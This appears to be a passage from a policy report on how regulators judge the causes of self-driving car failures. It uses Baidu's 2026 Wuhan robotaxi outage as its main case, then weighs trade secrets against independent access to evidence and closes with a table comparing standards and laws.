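Baidu's outage led four national government bodies to call in eight self-driving companies and tell them to inspect their own operations. In late April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new pilots or expand to other cities. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

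### Two accounts of the cause and an unexplained return

The police called the outage a "system failure", which says very little about the cause. Two more specific accounts followed.

In the first case, NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers, wanting to collect data, had ordered the moving cars to stop on the spot. Carscoops traces the claim to a single unnamed source. Investigators expected to finish their report by the end of May.

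In the second version, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed fallback that stopped them where they were. This version appears in 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which gives no source for it.

The repair depends on which account is correct. If engineers sent the command, Baidu needs to control who can send one, to how many cars at once, and on which roads. If the link failed, the cars must be able to reach a safe place without it. Baidu should be able to tell the two apart easily from its own records, because a command would appear in the server log just before the cars stopped, whereas a lost link would appear as a gap in the cars' messages. Neither account concerns how the driving network makes decisions, so a full explanation of that network would not have helped.

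On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again order rides in three districts of Wuhan. According to FintecDaily, the resumed service covered outer areas with simpler roads and avoided the busy centre, and users in one district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed what triggered the outage or what it had repaired, and it had not answered a reporter's questions. The legal terms of the return were not public either.

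Starting on quieter roads is a reasonable way to limit harm, since a stopped car is less dangerous there than on an elevated road. Baidu may have fully satisfied the authorities in private, but nobody outside the company and the government could judge whether it had met any standard of proof. On 18 August, Baidu updated the risk notice in its app, which lists network failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride. Other drivers, who might run into the back of a stalled robotaxi, have not accepted those risks.

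China's national rules are becoming more specific. A mandatory standard for ADSs, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The version that officials submitted for approval in June required a car's own onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help, according to 数智研究社. That requirement would contain the fault in the second account, and possibly the one in the first if it also stopped cars from obeying a dangerous command. But the standard applies to new vehicle types only from July 2027 and to all types a year later, so it did not bind the cars that returned in August.

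A draft revision of China's road traffic law, which legislators began to consider on 25 August, would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed while an ADS is driving. A company that thinks the system had nothing to do with a violation would have to prove it, which would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the logs. The provision does not set conditions for returning a fleet to the road.

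### Trade secrets and independent access

Companies have some good reasons not to hand over their logs and models. A rival could use them to learn how a system handles difficult junctions, and someone who wanted to block or trick the cars could search them for weaknesses. The logs also contain video of passengers and passers-by. In 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application, including details of how the company handles emergencies and analyses crashes. Waymo argued that disclosure would harm its business and discourage companies from being open with the regulator. A Sacramento court ruled in Waymo's favour.

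Companies can also make repairs sooner if they don't have to wait for an outside body to agree on the cause. Waymo installed its school bus repair within about a month of NHTSA opening its investigation, whereas the NTSB took 16 months to report on the first Florida crash. If Waymo's cars had stayed in service without the repair during such a wait, they would probably have passed more stopped school buses.

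A company can install a repair quickly without being the only judge of whether it works. The regulator could allow the repair at once, restrict where the cars drive, and test whether the claimed cause is correct while the cars are in limited service. This would require the company to keep the old software and the recordings from the failure.

The argument for giving outsiders access to the evidence is based on what happened when companies controlled it, as Tesla did after Joshua Brown's crash and Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A regulator that can see only the company's summary can't tell a careful investigation from a poor one, though these cases don't show that companies usually lie.

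Much of the dispute eases if officials can examine a company's records without making all of them public. NHTSA can demand confidential documents from a company and protect genuine trade secrets. The NTSB can subpoena records and publish its findings from them without releasing the source code. A regulator could also test a claimed cause of a failure on a sealed copy of the software.

Confidential access requires the public to trust the regulator. In Wuhan, officials may have seen everything and still left residents unable to tell why the cars had stopped or why they were back. A regulator could publish the claimed cause, the affected software version, the results of its checks and the conditions of the return without revealing much to competitors. Some details would still be hard to classify as public or confidential. The number of closed lanes a fleet passes each month would show whether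 a repair had worked, but it would also reveal to rivals where and how much the company drives.

The table uses the four levels of understanding to compare the standards and laws as of December 2026. For the laws, it lists the general requirements, but a regulator may demand more after a particular failure.

| Instrument | Status | Understanding required after a failure | Who judges the proof | Is the evidence public? |
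| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Enough of the cause to correct the car or its safety case | An independent assessor, possibly inside the company | No |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Counterfactual cause and scope | The company or its assessor | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Cause and scope, with some of the mechanism | The company or its assessor | No |
| AMLAS | Voluntary guidance | No set level; the company revises its argument for the component | The company or its assessor | No |
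| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Event record, with reasons for decisions at higher levels | The company or its assessor | Depends on the level chosen |
| US recall rules | Binding | A description of the defect and the remedy | The maker first; NHTSA can step in later | Filings yes, logs no |
| US crash reporting order | Binding | A basic event record, for crashes only | NHTSA collects the reports; they don't decide a return | Partly, since companies can withhold descriptions |
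| California permit rules | Binding | No fixed level; the company must correct the problem | DMV | Often only the decision |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Event data and a safety assessment; no general duty to explain the network | The approval authority | Mostly no |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Event record and an analysis of occurrences | The authority that granted the approval | Mostly no |
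| Britain's 2024 Act | Passed, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | No fixed level; inspectors look for causes and risks | The Secretary of State, with separate inspectors | Inspectors' findings more likely than logs |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 | Safe behaviour, including when the connection fails | Chinese authorities | In the Wuhan case, neither cause nor repair |
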